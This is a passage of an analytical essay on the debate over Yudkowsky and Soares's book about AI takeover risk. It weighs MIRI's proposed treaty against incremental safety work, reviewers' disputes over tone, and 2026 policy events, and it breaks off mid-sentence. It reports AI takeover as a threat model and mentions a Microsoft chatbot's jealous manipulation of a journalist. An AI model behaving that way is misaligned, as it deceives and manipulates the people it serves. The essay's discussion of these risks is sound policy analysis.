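This is a good argument for a register of chips but not for the rest of the treaty, because a ban on training and publishing makes the choice now instead of keeping it open. MIRI's best reply is that a register would become less useful over time as training gets more efficient. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, developers could train an equally capable model after three years with a twenty-seventh of the computing power, perhaps in clusters too small for the register to include. Governments also cannot recall a method once researchers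 have published it. People who want to wait for clearer warnings therefore need to say how long the register would remain useful, and neither Shlegeris nor MacAskill did so in these exchanges.

### Whether the treaty distracts from better work

MacAskill calls his strategy "everything and the kitchen sink". He would pursue many technical and policy measures that each help a bit, including ways to slow the period when AIs automate research, and he thinks many of them are easy wins. He fears that if the public adopts Yudkowsky and Soares's view, people might neglect these easy wins, accept bad bargains such as extreme centralisation, or despair. They might see no point in working on the problem if they believe that only a ban lasting decades could save humanity and that no such ban will ever happen. He has seen gloomy messages about climate change affect people this way. He added that none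 of this would justify misleading the public about what one believes.

Shlegeris also prefers relatively incremental measures, and in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* he called the book's recommendations poor. In the comments, he wrote that humanity is making a huge mistake by not being much more cautious, and that the world would handle AI extremely differently if most people shared his beliefs. But he wasn't sure that "pause now" was a good description of what such a world would do.

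Bensinger said that "this distracts from other things" is usually a bad argument. He guessed that campaigning for compute monitoring and regulation does little harm to other safety work, unless that work involves "risking the Earth by building superintelligent machines".

He has a point about the people, since a campaigner who would never have done laboratory research takes nothing away from it by campaigning. But campaigning and research do compete when both need the same scarce thing, such as a donor's money or a senator's limited time for AI. His exception matters more than either case, because MacAskill and Shlegeris think the most promising work is AI-assisted alignment, and the treaty would forbid much of it.

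Commenters who sided with MIRI questioned whether the easy wins were worth protecting. One asked MacAskill how a lot of small measures could add up to several decades of delay, or to an AI that doesn't kill everyone. The same commenter asked why one of his small measures couldn't be to propose a plan that would actually work. Another doubted that the easy wins would bring the risk of takeover below 50%, let alone to a comfortable 0.1%.

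MacAskill does not think the world needs decades of delay, and had asked what made MIRI so sure that other work would fall short. The second commenter asked in return how anyone could be sure that other work would be enough to make a moratorium unnecessary. Each was trying to put the burden of proof on the other, but neither question was about how much risk each approach would remove for the same effort, which a government with limited time needs to know.

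Mowshowitz had the same comparison in mind when he answered the blogger who wanted Yudkowsky and Soares to ask only for what politicians would consider, calling it "a math problem". He thinks smaller measures could help more than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, and that people who agree with him should work on those measures while saying they would also support the larger demand.

### The sum worked through

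The numbers in this example are invented, and neither side has endorsed them. Everything that humanity stands to lose counts as 1, and *p* is the risk of losing it to AI. A year of campaigning raises the chance of a treaty by one percentage point (*a* = 0.01), and the treaty would remove 80 per cent of the risk (*t* = 0.8). The same year spent on incremental measures would remove half a per cent of the risk (*i* = 0.005).

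If the treaty has no downsides, campaigning for it is worth *a* × *t* × *p*, and incremental work is worth *i* × *p*. The *p* cancels out, which leaves *a* × *t* = 0.008 against *i* = 0.005. Campaigning is therefore worth more whether the risk *p* is 95% or 5%.

But under a treaty, people would wait longer for new medicines, governments would gain intrusive powers, and enforcement could lead to war. Suppose these harms total *c* = 0.05 of what is at stake. Campaigning is then worth *a* × (*t* × *p* − *c*).

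| Risk from AI | Cost of the treaty | Value of campaigning for it | Value of incremental work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 0.0076 | 0.00475 |
| 5% | None | 0.0004 | 0.00025 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.0071 | 0.00475 |
| 5% | 0.05 | −0.0001 | 0.00025 |

Once the treaty's downsides are counted, someone who puts the risk at 95% should still campaign for the treaty, but someone who puts it at 5% should not. The two approaches are equally good at a risk of about 17%. Below about 6%, the downsides would outweigh the danger the treaty removed, so making the treaty more likely would do harm no matter how feasible it was.

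Several critics' estimates are close to these dividing lines. MacAskill's range of 1–40% includes both. The blogger Nostream put the risk at 10–20%, and Mowshowitz commented that anyone who believed this should favour not building superintelligence for a while, if that was possible. With the invented numbers, the answer changes at a point within Nostream's range.

The result depends just as much on *a* and *i*. If campaigning raised the chance of a treaty by half a percentage point instead of one, it would be worth 0.004 × *p* even if the treaty had no downside, and incremental work would be better at every level of risk. Doubling *i* has the same effect. Incremental work would also be better if, as MacAskill worries, halts were badly made and half of the treaties that campaigning produced had too many gaps to remove any risk, since *t* would then fall to 0.4 on average. If incremental measures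 removed only 0.001 of the risk, which is closer to MIRI's view, campaigning for a treaty would be better at any risk above about 7%.

Nobody has measured *a* or *i*, and each side's guess about *i* is tied to its guess about *p*. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is enormous largely because they think ordinary safety work won't help much, while MacAskill thinks it is smaller partly because he expects that work to help. So although the table combines a 95% risk with MacAskill's opinion of incremental measures, a real MIRI supporter would not hold both views.

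The sum also shows a weakness in MacAskill's first objection. He says that the treaty is extremely unlikely, but *a* is the difference that campaigning makes to its chances. A campaign that raised the chance from 1% to 2% would match the example, whereas campaigning would be pointless if the chance were 30% with or without it.

### The forecast after a year

Events in 2026 bear indirectly on the treaty's chances. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out in July. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) that OpenAI's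 chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei about the pace and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

On 25 September, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two countries to discuss AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Four days later, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

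None of these is a shutdown treaty. The incident channel could help two governments avoid misunderstanding an accident, but it doesn't limit anyone's chips or training runs. The accord is close to the kind of request Yudkowsky found absurd, in which companies volunteer for audits of a technology that might kill everyone. Trump also ruled out going further for now. In *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), the Associated Press reported that he would never "stifle" AI.

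His refusal is a serious obstacle, because MIRI's longer agreement would begin with only the United States and China and would need both. As of early October 2026, MacAskill's forecast has held up, but one year is a weak test. Scher and colleagues had already admitted that the political will did not exist, so MIRI did not expect a treaty by now either.

Bensinger had predicted that ideas could stop looking hopeless quite suddenly, and the conversation did change fast. A year after the book came out, the heads of two leading AI companies were saying in public that the industry should control its pace, and the two governments that matter most had agreed to talk about superintelligence. But the measures that governments and companies adopted in 2026 were incremental and mostly voluntary, which fits MacAskill's view of what is achievable. The two governments are due to talk again by November,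 and an agreement to count each other's chips would be the first real sign that MacAskill's view was too pessimistic.

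## Tone, and how reviewers and MIRI misread each other

Hashim thought that measures as drastic as a worldwide shutdown needed more careful writing than Yudkowsky and Soares had supplied. In Transformer he called their prose "unbearably smug and self-satisfied" and complained of tortuous sentences. One chapter opens by asking readers to imagine something, then assures them that nothing like it ever happened, "it being just a parable". He found 233 pages of such prose interminable, and thought the fantasy-novel flourishes made Yudkowsky and Soares look less competent.

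### What a rewrite would fix

Hashim objected to the book's tone more than any other critic inside the field did. An editor could fix most of his complaints about the prose by untangling sentences and cutting asides, without changing any claim. He also wanted to know why an AI with odd goals would exterminate people, and why the book contains so little of the recent evidence that its fears are starting to come true. He wanted fewer than five pages on nuclear reactors and Chernobyl. A reader asked him which of the arguments he disputed. His review mostly identifies steps that need more support, and it ends by agreeing that AI companies must stop making AI more capable at some point.

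His complaint about bombing data centres is harder to classify. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares had described their policies "in the most shocking way possible", when they could have observed that all international agreements rest implicitly on military force. But MIRI's draft treaty deliberately states the threat as a deterrent. If that works, milder wording would also weaken the policy, because a government planning a secret data centre would learn less from "other means" than from "air strikes".

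Collier also disliked the book's tone, but she would reject a politer version too. She found it "marginally less condescending" than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing, but "significantly less coherent". In chapter five, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a future full of flourishing people is not the most efficient way to fulfil strange alien purposes, and that they could end the chapter there. She thought they visibly resented having to go on and defend the point, though that resentment would be easy to edit out.

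Collier considers the book's argument incoherent. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs will have alien values because engineers grow them rather than design them. Collier points out that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand and argued that its values would change suddenly as it improved itself. She also objects that the book cites Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that flew into a jealous rage after failing to break up a journalist's marriage, as evidence of strange drives. It does not mention that developers have since made such outbursts very rare.

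Collier wrote in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED* that "even if I fully agreed with all of its conclusions", she would not think the book made a strong case for them. Her complaint is substantive. She doubts that the premises support the conclusions, and neither a politer tone nor a change of mind about AI would have resolved that.

Shlegeris mentions Hashim's complaint in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* and says he didn't find the sentences tortuous at all. He is a huge fan of Yudkowsky's fiction, and he thought the audiobook's narrator did a hilarious job with the parables. He still rejected the thesis, so better prose would not have won him over. He later added that the thesis being wrong was a bigger problem than he had first thought, because everyone like him who recommends the book has to warn people that it is overblown.

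Piper sounds more like Hashim when she calls the book "a pretty maddening experience to read" in The Argument. But her reason is that it proves a fair bit less than it states, which a change of style wouldn't fix.

Reviewers disagreed about which parts were well written. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Piper thought the writing was weak in the first half and stronger in the second, while the journalist Timothy Lee, who doubts the central arguments, liked the first few chapters best. John Pressman, another critic, objected to the parables because he thought a real and urgent threat "does not begin with Once Upon a Time", and MacAskill found them distracting. But a commenter under Shlegeris's review found them much easier to follow than Yudkowsky's older dialogues.

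These are mostly differences in taste among people who have read a lot about AI risk, and they are little evidence of how the book affects anyone else. Alexander noticed that each camp also believes its own style is better public relations. Incrementalists think moderation keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks the public is sick of carefully tested messages and might respond to a blunt one.

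### The charge of exaggeration

Some people went further and said that Yudkowsky and Soares should never have published the book under such a title. Raymond Arnold answered them in *The title is reasonable*, which separates three complaints that are often mixed together.

One accusation is that Yudkowsky and Soares dishonestly exaggerated the danger. Arnold thinks this is clearly false, because years of consistent writing show that they believe what they say. Mowshowitz adds that the book's advertising uses the slogan "we wish we were exaggerating".

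Another criticism is that Yudkowsky and Soares are wildly overconfident and will discredit the whole field. Arnold thinks people deserve blame for this only if they build a media campaign on obvious errors, and he sees no obvious errors here. He is less confident than they are. He gives about a 60% chance that everyone would die if somebody built the AI they describe, and about an 80% chance that the result would be a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover.

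He has most sympathy for the complaint that extreme and simple views get more attention than accurate ones. He agrees that sensational claims have an advantage, but he thinks people are also biased towards believing that things will be okay and nothing major needs to change. He advises anyone who thinks a falsehood is spreading to write down what is true and argue for it. After a reader objected, he added that careful writing is also at a disadvantage, but one small enough that it is still worth doing.

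Arnold's answer about honesty doesn't settle the question of overconfidence. A forecaster could sincerely believe there is a 98% chance of a flood when her evidence supports only 60%. She wouldn't be exaggerating, but people who trusted her would still be misled.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda criticised Yudkowsky and Soares on roughly these grounds in the comments. He disagreed with the title and the thesis, but didn't think they had committed "any great epistemic sin". He thought they were defending a probability above 98%, and that one above 20% would be highly defensible and enough to justify many of their conclusions. Arnold suspected that Nanda was reacting to a general air of confidence rather than to the arguments. Nanda replied that his real objection wasn't to any single argument. He thought the situation was too complicated for anyone to be that sure without incredibly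 good arguments, and ideally a lot of data.

Another commenter accused Yudkowsky and Soares of a motte-and-bailey, making a bold claim and retreating to a safer one when challenged. The bold claim was that everyone will die on the current path unless there is a miracle or a long pause, perhaps of more than fifteen years. The safer one was the qualified claim, read as covering only scaled-up current methods. Arnold admitted that his own phrasing had been a bit like a motte-and-bailey and decided to edit his essay.

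This charge doesn't fit any of Arnold's three complaints very well, because a person can sincerely hold both claims, with decent reasons for each, and still confuse readers by moving between them. The charge is close to Shlegeris's objection to how the book uses its title.

Arnold also wondered whether something like "If anyone builds it, everyone loses" would have let more of the field support the book, and answered "maybe". That wording changes the claim as well as the tone, because people who survived under the permanent rule of a machine would have lost without dying. Critics who doubt that a takeover would kill everyone would have less to dispute.

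A commenter on Shlegeris's review defended the simpler message because of its likely results. He guessed that another carefully hedged warning would have a 5% chance of tipping the debate, while a blunt book would have a 50% chance of making AI risk a major topic. The reply was that Shlegeris and Yudkowsky would both say that people should make shocking statements only if they are true. If Yudkowsky had believed what Shlegeris believes, he would have looked for a title that was just as bold but honest. The reply seems right, because the commenter's percentages could help an author decide how to present a belief he already holds but are no reason to hold it.

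### Reviewers who did not sound alarmed

MIRI and its allies also complained about tone. They thought many reviewers described a terrifying danger and then sounded calm about it. People in the field call it a "missing mood" when someone states a view without the feeling that ought to come with it.

Bensinger thought that anyone who had really absorbed MacAskill's picture of AI would argue for it with the urgency you would feel if your family were about to board a flight with a one in ten chance of crashing. You would stop them. If it were the only flight out of a war zone, you might let them board, but you would be desperate for a better option and loud about how bad things were.

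The writer Aella compared the reviewers to scientists responding to a colleague's book that warns the public an asteroid is coming. The scientists write essays complaining that he never addressed their objection that the asteroid is 20% slower than he says. Aella said she would feel better if more of them began by saying that they too were very worried. Mowshowitz quotes the passage and notes that Aella is biased.

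Her comparison assumes that the scientists agree about where the asteroid is going. MacAskill and Shlegeris think humanity has a fair chance of avoiding a takeover. A slower asteroid might also leave time to deflect it, so its speed could be the most important fact in the discussion. But the opening she asks for would be easy for a reviewer to add, and most of the critics inside the field could have written it truthfully.

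Gary Marcus began his review by listing points where he agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares, including that nobody has solved alignment and that governments should be more concerned. Mowshowitz thought Marcus then misread them. For instance, Marcus argued that AIs have shown no malice, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect indifference. Mowshowitz still called it "quite a good review", because Marcus had not let his disagreements distract from the central warning.

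Some critics answered that they sound calm only among friends. In the discussion of *This is a review of the reviews*, someone asked whether the "persnickety" internal critics meant to promote the book, or at least not play down its thesis. One replied that they had recommended it to acquaintances, and would promote it without the nitpicking if they had a bigger platform.

A commenter under Arnold's essay described adjusting to the audience. The commenter tells AI safety people that even undignified plans have much more than a 1% chance of working, and tells people who just think AI is cool that the technology is insanely dangerous. The commenter thought it was fine to take shared fears for granted on a specialist forum, but accepted that the complaint about mood was very reasonable for writing meant for a broad audience.

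MacAskill's review was in between. He wrote it like a note to colleagues but posted it on Twitter, where it got more than a hundred thousand views.

### How Bensinger misread MacAskill

MacAskill wrote in his review that "the risk of misaligned AI takeover is enormously important". He gave the book some praise for its plain speaking, but almost everything else in the review was criticism of its arguments. He placed the sentence dismissing the treaty directly under a quotation about making it illegal for AI companies to charge ahead, so a literal reader would take him to be rejecting any law that would stop them.

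Bensinger took it that way, writing that MacAskill was "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen". He reasoned that someone giving such advice would have to believe that AI progress will stay gradual and that weak AIs will help solve alignment in time. They would also have to believe that even the most careless companies will act responsibly, or that the careful ones will restrain them without help from government monitoring, and that whoever builds superintelligence will use it wisely. Bensinger said several times that he might have misunderstood.

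Bensinger was also relying on other parts of the review. MacAskill had described people and AIs aligning a series of ever stronger AIs, which sounded to Bensinger like a proposal to reach the stronger ones as fast as possible. MacAskill had also addressed the worry that people might be unable to make deals with AIs, writing that the right response was to make sure they could. Bensinger had expected him to say that in that case perhaps nobody should build a misaligned superintelligence.

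Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that Bensinger was putting too much weight on one paragraph of MacAskill's review. He agreed that, read literally, it implied a crazy worldview, but thought MacAskill had surely meant the narrower claim that an immediate worldwide ban enforced with crude tools was very unlikely to happen and could easily backfire. Habryka disliked the review for several other reasons, and thought MacAskill had been far too dismissive of the book's policies. Greenblatt also thought Bensinger had got MacAskill's views wrong. Bensinger added an apology to the top of his post in case they were right.

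Shlegeris then contacted him privately, and Bensinger later published the conversation. Shlegeris thought the description of MacAskill's views was "a ridiculous straw man". At first he had suspected dishonesty or sloppiness, but he now guessed that Bensinger was genuinely confused. As Shlegeris understood it, MacAskill thought there was maybe a 5% chance of an AI takeover, considered that risk much too high, and regarded the AI companies as reckless and incompetent about the danger.

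He kept asking what Bensinger had made of the words "enormously important". Bensinger said the line hadn't stuck out to him, and that it might have been a polite way of saying that a takeover had a one in 10,000 chance and was still among the most serious risks society faces. He remembered MacAskill being mostly unconcerned about near-term catastrophes in the past. He also wondered whether this was just how an Oxford philosopher says the world is playing Russian roulette.

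Shlegeris thought the mistake was typical of MIRI. When someone predicts that things will probably be fine because of some feature of the world, MIRI staff often treat the prediction as a plan that is meant to guarantee success. They can misread an objection to an argument in the same way. MacAskill had complained that the book neglects the help that earlier AIs could give, and Bensinger answered as if MacAskill had proposed relying on that help for everyone's survival.

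Shlegeris had also asked AI models to compare the summary with the review, and they judged the summary inaccurate and unfair. This suggests that a patient reader could have interpreted the review correctly. It is weaker evidence of how people scrolling through Twitter understood the review, and Bensinger still expected most of them to draw conclusions like his.

Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident. He said he should have set out the tensions he saw in the review and asked MacAskill how he would resolve them, instead of guessing his position and attacking the guess. But he also thought MacAskill had been "unvirtuously cagey or spin-y" about his views, and he found it funny that nobody seemed equally bothered by the many ways he believed MacAskill had misrepresented MIRI. Shlegeris disagreed that MacAskill had been evasive.

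MacAskill replied after some delay that Bensinger had misunderstood him in the ways Shlegeris, Greenblatt and Habryka had described, and that he hadn't meant to be cagey. He accepted that he had worded the sentence about the treaty poorly. He was somewhat sympathetic to the complaint about mood, because many readers wouldn't know his broader views. He was happy to say that the option to slow AI down in future would be extremely valuable and that "the current situation is f-ing crazy". But he rejected the suggestion, which he had seen on Twitter, that people worried about AI should be uniting instead of disagreeing.

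The two statements MacAskill offered would probably have prevented the misunderstanding if he had put them at the top of his review. Tone was only part of the trouble, because the statements gave readers information about his opinions that the review left out, and wording the same claims more tactfully would not have added it. A more tactful review could have dropped his remark about parables, but it would still have included his objections to the evolution analogy and the treaty.

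Harms joined in last. Bensinger had thanked him for help with the reply, but Harms viewed the review much more warmly. He thanked MacAskill for writing it and said he broadly liked it, though he disagreed with its bottom line and some of its arguments.

### What the two sides shared

After talking to Shlegeris, Bensinger listed the parts of MIRI's view that MacAskill seemed to accept. MacAskill's own reply and review confirm at least these:

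- An AI takeover is a real and very important risk.
- The present situation is crazy.
- Governments should be able to monitor computing power, and society is better off with more ways to intervene.
- People should have the option of slowing AI development later.
- If AIs start to automate AI research, the world should slow that process down.

MacAskill also wrote that he would not dispute a book that said only that the risk was worryingly high. If it had called a halt or slowdown one good strategy among many, he would have argued mostly about the details. Bensinger also listed the claims that the companies are wildly irresponsible and that a slowdown or halt would be good in principle. The first claim came from Shlegeris's description, and MacAskill didn't repeat it.

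Bensinger said this overlap mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20–50% or something worse. He wanted reviewers to emphasise it, especially when addressing an audience of a hundred thousand people. Shlegeris still defended reviewers' right to answer the book's stronger claim.

Even after the confusion was cleared up, MacAskill saw no case for treating a moratorium as the only hope and thought a gradual transition to superintelligence would help a great deal. Bensinger, by contrast, compares a sudden transition to driving off a 2,000-foot cliff and a gradual one to driving off a 200-foot cliff.

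MacAskill and MIRI disagreed most sharply about the current pace of AI progress. MacAskill tentatively thinks that faster progress now is mildly good, while MIRI wants a halt. If a government asked them whether to delay a large training run this year, MIRI would say yes and MacAskill might well say no. Bensinger was wrong that MacAskill wanted a race to superintelligence, but the two sides did want different things, as he said. Better wording would only have made that disagreement clearer.

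### How critics misread MIRI

Bensinger had a point when he said that each side had misread the other. MacAskill had overstated MIRI's pessimism about what people can learn from weaker AIs. Mowshowitz said that reading Collier's review felt like watching someone argue "with a phantom", because she treated Yudkowsky and Soares's argument as dependent on sudden progress, which they deny. Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI safety, told her that they would not recognise her description of their position. He thought a similar criticism would be a good one, that Yudkowsky had expected AI to pass very quickly from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's and had turned out to be quite wrong.

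Arnold gives Yudkowsky some of the blame for such misreadings. He writes that in live conversation and comment threads, Yudkowsky often talks to people as if they were idiots, refuses to consider other ways of framing a question, and reduces critics' views to the nearest straw man. Arnold doesn't find this tone in the book, but Collier does, at least as a subtext. Both had already read a great deal of Yudkowsky, and readers who know his harsher writing may read the same tone into a milder book.

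Mowshowitz and Pressman also misunderstood each other. Pressman had called the book "okay" and agreed with most of its individual statements. Mowshowitz wrote that Pressman's review contained a lot of personal animus and presented its case in a hostile and esoteric way. Puzzled, Pressman asked what he had done to upset Mowshowitz, since he thought he had been nicer than most people expected. Mowshowitz answered that he had been more frustrated than angry, and that he had read anger into the review. He said that if his response came across as angry, that was partly his own fault. A third person admitted misunderstanding one section of the review on a first reading.

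### How long is "quite a while"?

The two commenters who compared estimates under Shlegeris's review disagreed partly because they understood a phrase differently. The pessimist said that a good ending required holding off superintelligence for "quite a while", which the other found "pretty wild". But the second commenter's own hopeful scenario included "several additional years" for safety work, which the pessimist already counted as quite a while. After clearing this up, they still disagreed about how long a pause to aim for.

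One participant in the same thread sketched a passage that the book could have included, which is the kind of rewriting that would settle whether a complaint is about tone. The passage would tell readers that weaker AIs will probably have transformed the world before superintelligence arrives, and list ways this might help or hurt, from automated alignment research to people falling in love with AIs and campaigning for their rights. The pessimist liked the idea but objected to one sentence, which said that all this uncertainty should lower our confidence that everyone will die. He expected the weaker AIs to create so much economic momentum that stopping would become harder. The two could agree on the tone and nearly all the content, but they disagreed about whether the years before superintelligence make people safer.

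Another commenter compared the reviews by Shlegeris, MacAskill and Piper and found no specific complaint that all three clearly shared. He suggested that such critics accept the core thesis and disagree only on nuances. Shlegeris, who had discussed the subject a lot with the other two, replied that the three had emphasised different disagreements.

Bensinger and this commenter both read too much into what reviews left out. MacAskill had not mentioned various points on which he agreed with MIRI, and Bensinger inferred that he disagreed. The commenter assumed that when a critic left out an objection others had raised, that critic agreed with MIRI on the point. Short reviews, like the one MacAskill posted on Twitter, leave out most of what their writers think.

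## Whether the book helped or hurt more moderate safety work

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for people new to arguments that most of their critics in the field had followed for years. Critics who worried about the book's effects were therefore guessing how newcomers would react, and some admitted it. Collier wrote that she couldn't begin to guess whether ordinary readers would find the book convincing, and Shlegeris said he wasn't very good at predicting what laypeople would think.

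Moderate safety work also depends on strangers, such as donors deciding whether to fund research and legislators deciding whether to take a meeting about audits.

### Two bets about persuasion

Scott Alexander came across the disagreement as a grantmaker in 2024, when he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of newer groups that had a famous scientist as their spokesman or many Harvard graduates. MIRI answered "moral clarity".

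Alexander counts himself among the incrementalists, who might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5, 15 or 30 per cent. They want to keep AI companies honest, help the more responsible ones stay competitive, and study how AIs come to have goals. They would decide on bigger steps when dangerous AI is closer and they understand it better. Until then, they try not to sound wild, so that people with influence keep talking to them.

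MIRI doesn't expect a clear warning to arrive in time. According to Alexander, it thinks the incrementalists are preparing for an asteroid by putting on hard hats. On that view, annoying the incrementalists does little harm, and a blunt warning may do a lot of good if the public is ready for it.

Alexander thinks both sides are sincere, but each also expects its own style to be more persuasive. That is a reason to discount both forecasts, since each side wants its preferred approach to work, whether that is speaking bluntly or maintaining contacts in government.

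He also described an obstacle for anyone raising an alarm. People hear about many possible catastrophes, such as falling sperm counts or dying insects, that would change everything if they were true. Few people have time to investigate them all, so most shrug and wait for firmer evidence. This habit has prevented some terrible overreactions. Fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force, and a more serious global response would have been far worse. But it also left countries unprepared for COVID when the disease was still confined to China. Alexander suspected that a persuasive book would have to explain why AI deserves an exception, and he wasn't sure that this one did.

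He thought the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose was about the right response, given their beliefs, and saw most of it as nuclear arms control applied to chips. But he would have spent fewer pages on it, saying only that governments should follow the usual arms control playbook, because hostile critics love to quote the part about bombing a rogue state's data centres. He compared the chapter to socialists discussing which jobs they will have in the commune after the revolution. He accepted that the major powers could inspect data centres if they all wanted to, but he wanted to know how anyone would get them to agree. He found little on this beyond asking leaders to signal that they are open to a treaty and asking everyone else to spread the word, protest and vote.

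Alexander also repeated a cynical description of a book as a ritual object that powers a media blitz, after which the public remembers about a paragraph. MacAskill asked GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, what readers would think this book was about. It predicted that they would see a manifesto for shutting everything down at once, with governments prepared to sabotage or bomb rogue data centres. A model's prediction is weaker evidence than a survey of readers, but if it is right, the paragraph people remember would include the air strikes that Alexander wanted to play down.

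Alexander was reluctant to predict failure because he had once been badly wrong about Yudkowsky. About fifteen years earlier, Yudkowsky decided to help AI safety by writing a Harry Potter fan novel. Alexander and many others gently suggested that this was a poor use of time for almost the only person working full-time on the problem. Hundreds of thousands of people read the novel, and Alexander still meets MIT students who admit in private that it brought them into AI safety.

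One success doesn't show that the next long shot will work. Still, the story gives some reason to doubt that Yudkowsky's writing competes with moderate work, because new people in the field can choose to do moderate work. Alexander called a public campaign for arms control on chips "a stretch", and said this was partly why he puts his own effort into moderate demands such as more transparency from OpenAI. But most Americans who had an opinion of AI already disliked it, and he wondered whether exactly the right book could turn that hostility into a political force.

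### Donors, readers and rival authors

MacAskill believed that a blunt message had already cost the field money. In 2024 he tried to persuade someone to start funding AI safety who took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and was rich enough to double the field's philanthropic funding. The conversation was "a total misfire". The potential donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, was sure that this would never happen, and was annoyed at hearing what they considered a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME was a big factor.

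The conversation took place a year before the book came out, so it is at most evidence about the article, and MacAskill was only guessing at the cause. But it does show how the book could hurt moderate safety work. The donor couldn't tell such work apart from a ban, even with MacAskill there to explain the difference, so he or she didn't reject it on its merits. A bestseller could spread the same confusion much further.

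A commenter who favours a pause responded by doubting that anyone who dismissed stopping AI as a dumb idea could really take the risk seriously. That may be a fair criticism of the donor, but it wouldn't have raised the money.

Despite this experience, MacAskill described himself as "pretty agnostic" about whether Yudkowsky and Soares are doing good or harm overall by shouting their message.

In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris listed several possible harms, including that some readers would believe the parts he thinks are wrong. He considered this only slightly bad, and better than their never encountering a serious argument about AI risk. Another was that the most unreasonable parts would put other readers off. Readers who shared the opinion of the prose that Hashim gave in Transformer might stop before reaching those parts. Quitting from boredom probably does the field little harm,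 but a reader who finishes the book and decides that everyone worried about AI is a crank may ignore the next person who raises the subject.

Shlegeris also worried that the book's success would make Yudkowsky and Soares more prominent as spokesmen for AI safety, as he expected it to. He thought they were less likeable and persuasive in unscripted interviews than on the page. He said they sometimes strike machine learning researchers as blowhards, partly because they don't know much about the practical side of the subject, and he didn't want important people taking their advice. But he repeatedly said that the effect depended on whom they displaced. AI safety loses something if a television producer would otherwise have booked a better-informed researcher, but it probably gains if the producer would otherwise have run a segment about chatbots and homework.

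Shlegeris had feared that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would displace a similar book and publicity tour by someone more reasonable. He became less worried after reading it, because he found it hard to imagine anyone writing a much better one.

Vaniver, a commenter under the review, disagreed with Shlegeris about the economics and expected the book to create demand for books, articles and interviews by people who disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had already left people wanting more books like it. Publishers and broadcasters don't have a fixed number of places for the subject, and an editor who has just seen a book on AI risk become a bestseller is more likely to buy another. Vaniver also doubted that any author Shlegeris would consider more reasonable was willing to write such a book.

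In the comments, Darren McKee asked whether Shlegeris had read *Uncontrollable*, McKee's own introduction to AI risk for general readers. Shlegeris hadn't, and apologised in case he had been wrong to say that no other resource for laypeople was half as good as the new book. Another commenter had thought there was a 75% chance that the new book would overtake McKee's, but after listening to it still ranked McKee's first.

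So at least one alternative was already on sale, and the head of a leading safety group had not opened it. Its problem seems to have been that it received too little attention, which supports Vaniver's view more than the fear of crowding out. Sales of *Uncontrollable* before and after September 2025 would be better evidence, since they would show whether a famous book on the subject draws readers to the others.

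### What a louder demand can do for a quieter one

Mowshowitz thought bold claims could help even people who reject them. He wrote in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an eye-catching claim opens a discussion in which others can disagree with it and endorse something related. He agreed with Arnold that it makes sense for some people to ask for what they think is necessary while others ask for what they think is achievable. People who call for a ban might make it easier to discuss one, and so help those who want audits to get them.

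A volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, described a "pincer movement" in which radicals prepare an audience for moderates to persuade. The volunteer said this effect was a reason to worry less about doing harm if the radical position was wrong, but not the reason for taking that position.

Moderates may also need the public pressure that a frightening book can create. PauseAI's campaigners say a member of the European Parliament told them she agreed with them but could not act without public support. Moderates seeking incremental changes would face the same problem with her, even if they had excellent contacts.

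One risk is that opponents will treat every safety advocate as a supporter of the most extreme proposal. Mowshowitz accepted that they will try, and said that plenty already do, but he thought the damage was "priced in" because an opponent can always find an extremist or invent one. This is a good reply to the worry about professional lobbyists, since they could quote Yudkowsky's TIME article for more than two years before the book appeared. It is less reassuring about people like MacAskill's donor, who had no wish to smear anyone.

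Zack Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, worried about credibility. Mowshowitz read him as thinking that sounding so confident gets people dismissed and keeps the public from seeing other serious risks. Mowshowitz answered "maybe" to the first claim and rejected the second.

MIRI also does some moderate work itself. In 2024 and 2025 its governance team joined the groups drafting the European Union's code of practice for AI, hoping to make the rules more relevant to misaligned AI. In late 2025 it said it wanted to work out which steps governments could take at different levels of political will, including the next laws needed to monitor chips. A politician who is alarmed by the book but thinks the treaty is impossible could still go to MIRI for help with a more modest bill.

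### Experiments on radical groups and their allies

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and they have long disagreed about how it affects moderate allies. It could make them look reasonable by comparison (a contrast effect) or guilty by association (an assimilation effect). MacAskill's donor is an example of assimilation, whereas Mowshowitz and the PauseAI volunteer are counting on contrast.

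Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. In the first, about 1,100 people read about an animal rights group. The group had either a moderate agenda of better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating, or a radical agenda of ending all human use of animals for food. The researchers also varied its tactics. The group either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic and poured blood and entrails over meat trucks, with some members advocating violence.

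Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it. Their average answers were:

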